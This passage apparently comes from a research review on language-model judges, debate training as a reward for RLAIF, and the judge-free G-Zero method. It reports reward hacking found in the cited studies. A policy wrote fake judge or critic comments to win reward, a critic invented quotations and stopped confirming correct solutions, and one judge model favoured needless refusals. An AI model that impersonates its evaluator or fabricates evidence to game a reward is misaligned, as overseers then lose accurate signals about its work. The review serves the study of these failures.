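The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou asked judges of different sizes to commit to their own solutions before choosing among 16 programs for each coding problem. This cut the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one.

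The 23-point gap is much worse than the GSM8K results, probably because two correct programs rarely look alike. The judge could use its own solution only as a guide when scoring the other program and couldn't rely on an exact match, so the ceiling no longer applied.

### Training a critic against the policy

Debate helps the judge in another way, by having a second model look for faults in the answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already trained models to argue for opposing answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate as the reward for training a policy to solve problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

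Their policy was a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of them itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- *Solver only.* The policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
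- *Solver and critic.* The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a critique of the solution before the judge decides.
- *Solver, critic and rebuttal.* The solver also replies to the critique.
- *Answer key.* A program checks the answer, which shows roughly the best result to expect.

The judge votes eight times. If six votes favor the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training updates the policy as both solver and critic. None of the three arrangements with a judge uses the answer key.

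They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In terms of the policy's accuracy $a$, the judge's acceptance rate $p$, and the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepts, $T$ and $F$, the coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = (T-F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose 70 per cent of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 95 per cent of those. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61 if the judge accepts 40 per cent of the wrong answers, and 0.23 if it accepts 80 per cent of them. The MCC also falls when the judge rejects more correct answers, so a lower value doesn't always mean more false positives.

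With the solver alone, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose, and accuracy on unseen problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent with the solver alone, 74.7 with the critic and 77.3 with the answer key, so the critic made up about 45 per cent of the difference between the other two. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that the critic's peak was really higher than the solver's alone, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one question as independent.

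The stability matters more than the 2 points, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs also used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to exploit its judge, so the critic may not account for all of the delay. Comparing the policies at equal distances from the starting model would separate the two causes.

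The solver-only policy learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't use these tricks late in training, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

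When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level that a critic alone had achieved with the normal judge. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking it to score one, and a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

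### What the critic learns

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

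Even with the limits, the critic became less honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely later. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer, which has to withstand the strongest attack. But the solver and critic share the same weights, so the deployed model has also learned to bluff. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

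The critic seems to be limited by the judge rather than by a lack of skill. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones well when the researchers trained it with true labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Debate can achieve less when the judge doesn't respond to good arguments.

### Open-ended answers

An essay has no final answer to match, so none of the ceilings above apply. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a marking guide before it reads the essay, but leaves this to future work. Guides from a stronger model didn't prevent collapse in the earlier study of reasoning judges, though guides that the judge writes itself might.

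Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing debate on such tasks by using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That measure can fail, as when the gold model gave its highest scores to needless refusals.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a short hint. The other, the generator, answers the request once with the hint and once without it. The answer written with the hint becomes the chosen one, the other becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the generator on the pair. The proposer's reward, less penalties for long hints and repeated questions, is

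$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

where $x$ is the request, $h$ the hint and $y$ the generator's unaided answer, which has $N$ tokens. The reward is high when the hint makes the generator much less likely to write its original answer. Both models then train again in the next round.

This leaves no judge to flatter, but the label still assumes that the hint made the answer better. The reward measures only how much the hint changed the answer. If the generator correctly dates the Suez Canal's opening to 1869 and a hint gives 1859, the reward could be high, and the wrong answer would be labelled as the chosen one. Huang and colleagues train only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, partly to avoid hints that give away the answer. This would remove some bad hints but not all. Their proof that the method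 approaches the best possible policy assumes that few labels are wrong, and it guarantees a good policy only in some round, not necessarily the last.

The table gives their results over two rounds, in per cent. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the AlpacaEval answers. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check.

| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
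|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.94 | 9.07 | 8.47 | 24.12 | 23.88 | 27.86 |
| IFEval, all instructions met | 43.07 | 42.33 | 43.81 | 58.41 | 58.59 | 59.52 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.42 | 12.19 | 11.15 | 5.94 | 6.35 | 6.77 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.19 | 11.36 | 12.40 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.63 |

Most of the changes are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. The method seems to do little harm over two rounds, but two rounds are too few to tell whether wrong labels build up. More than 70 per cent of the first-round training pairs for the Qwen model came from advice, writing and other open-ended requests, but none of these tests checks whether its answers to such requests are true.
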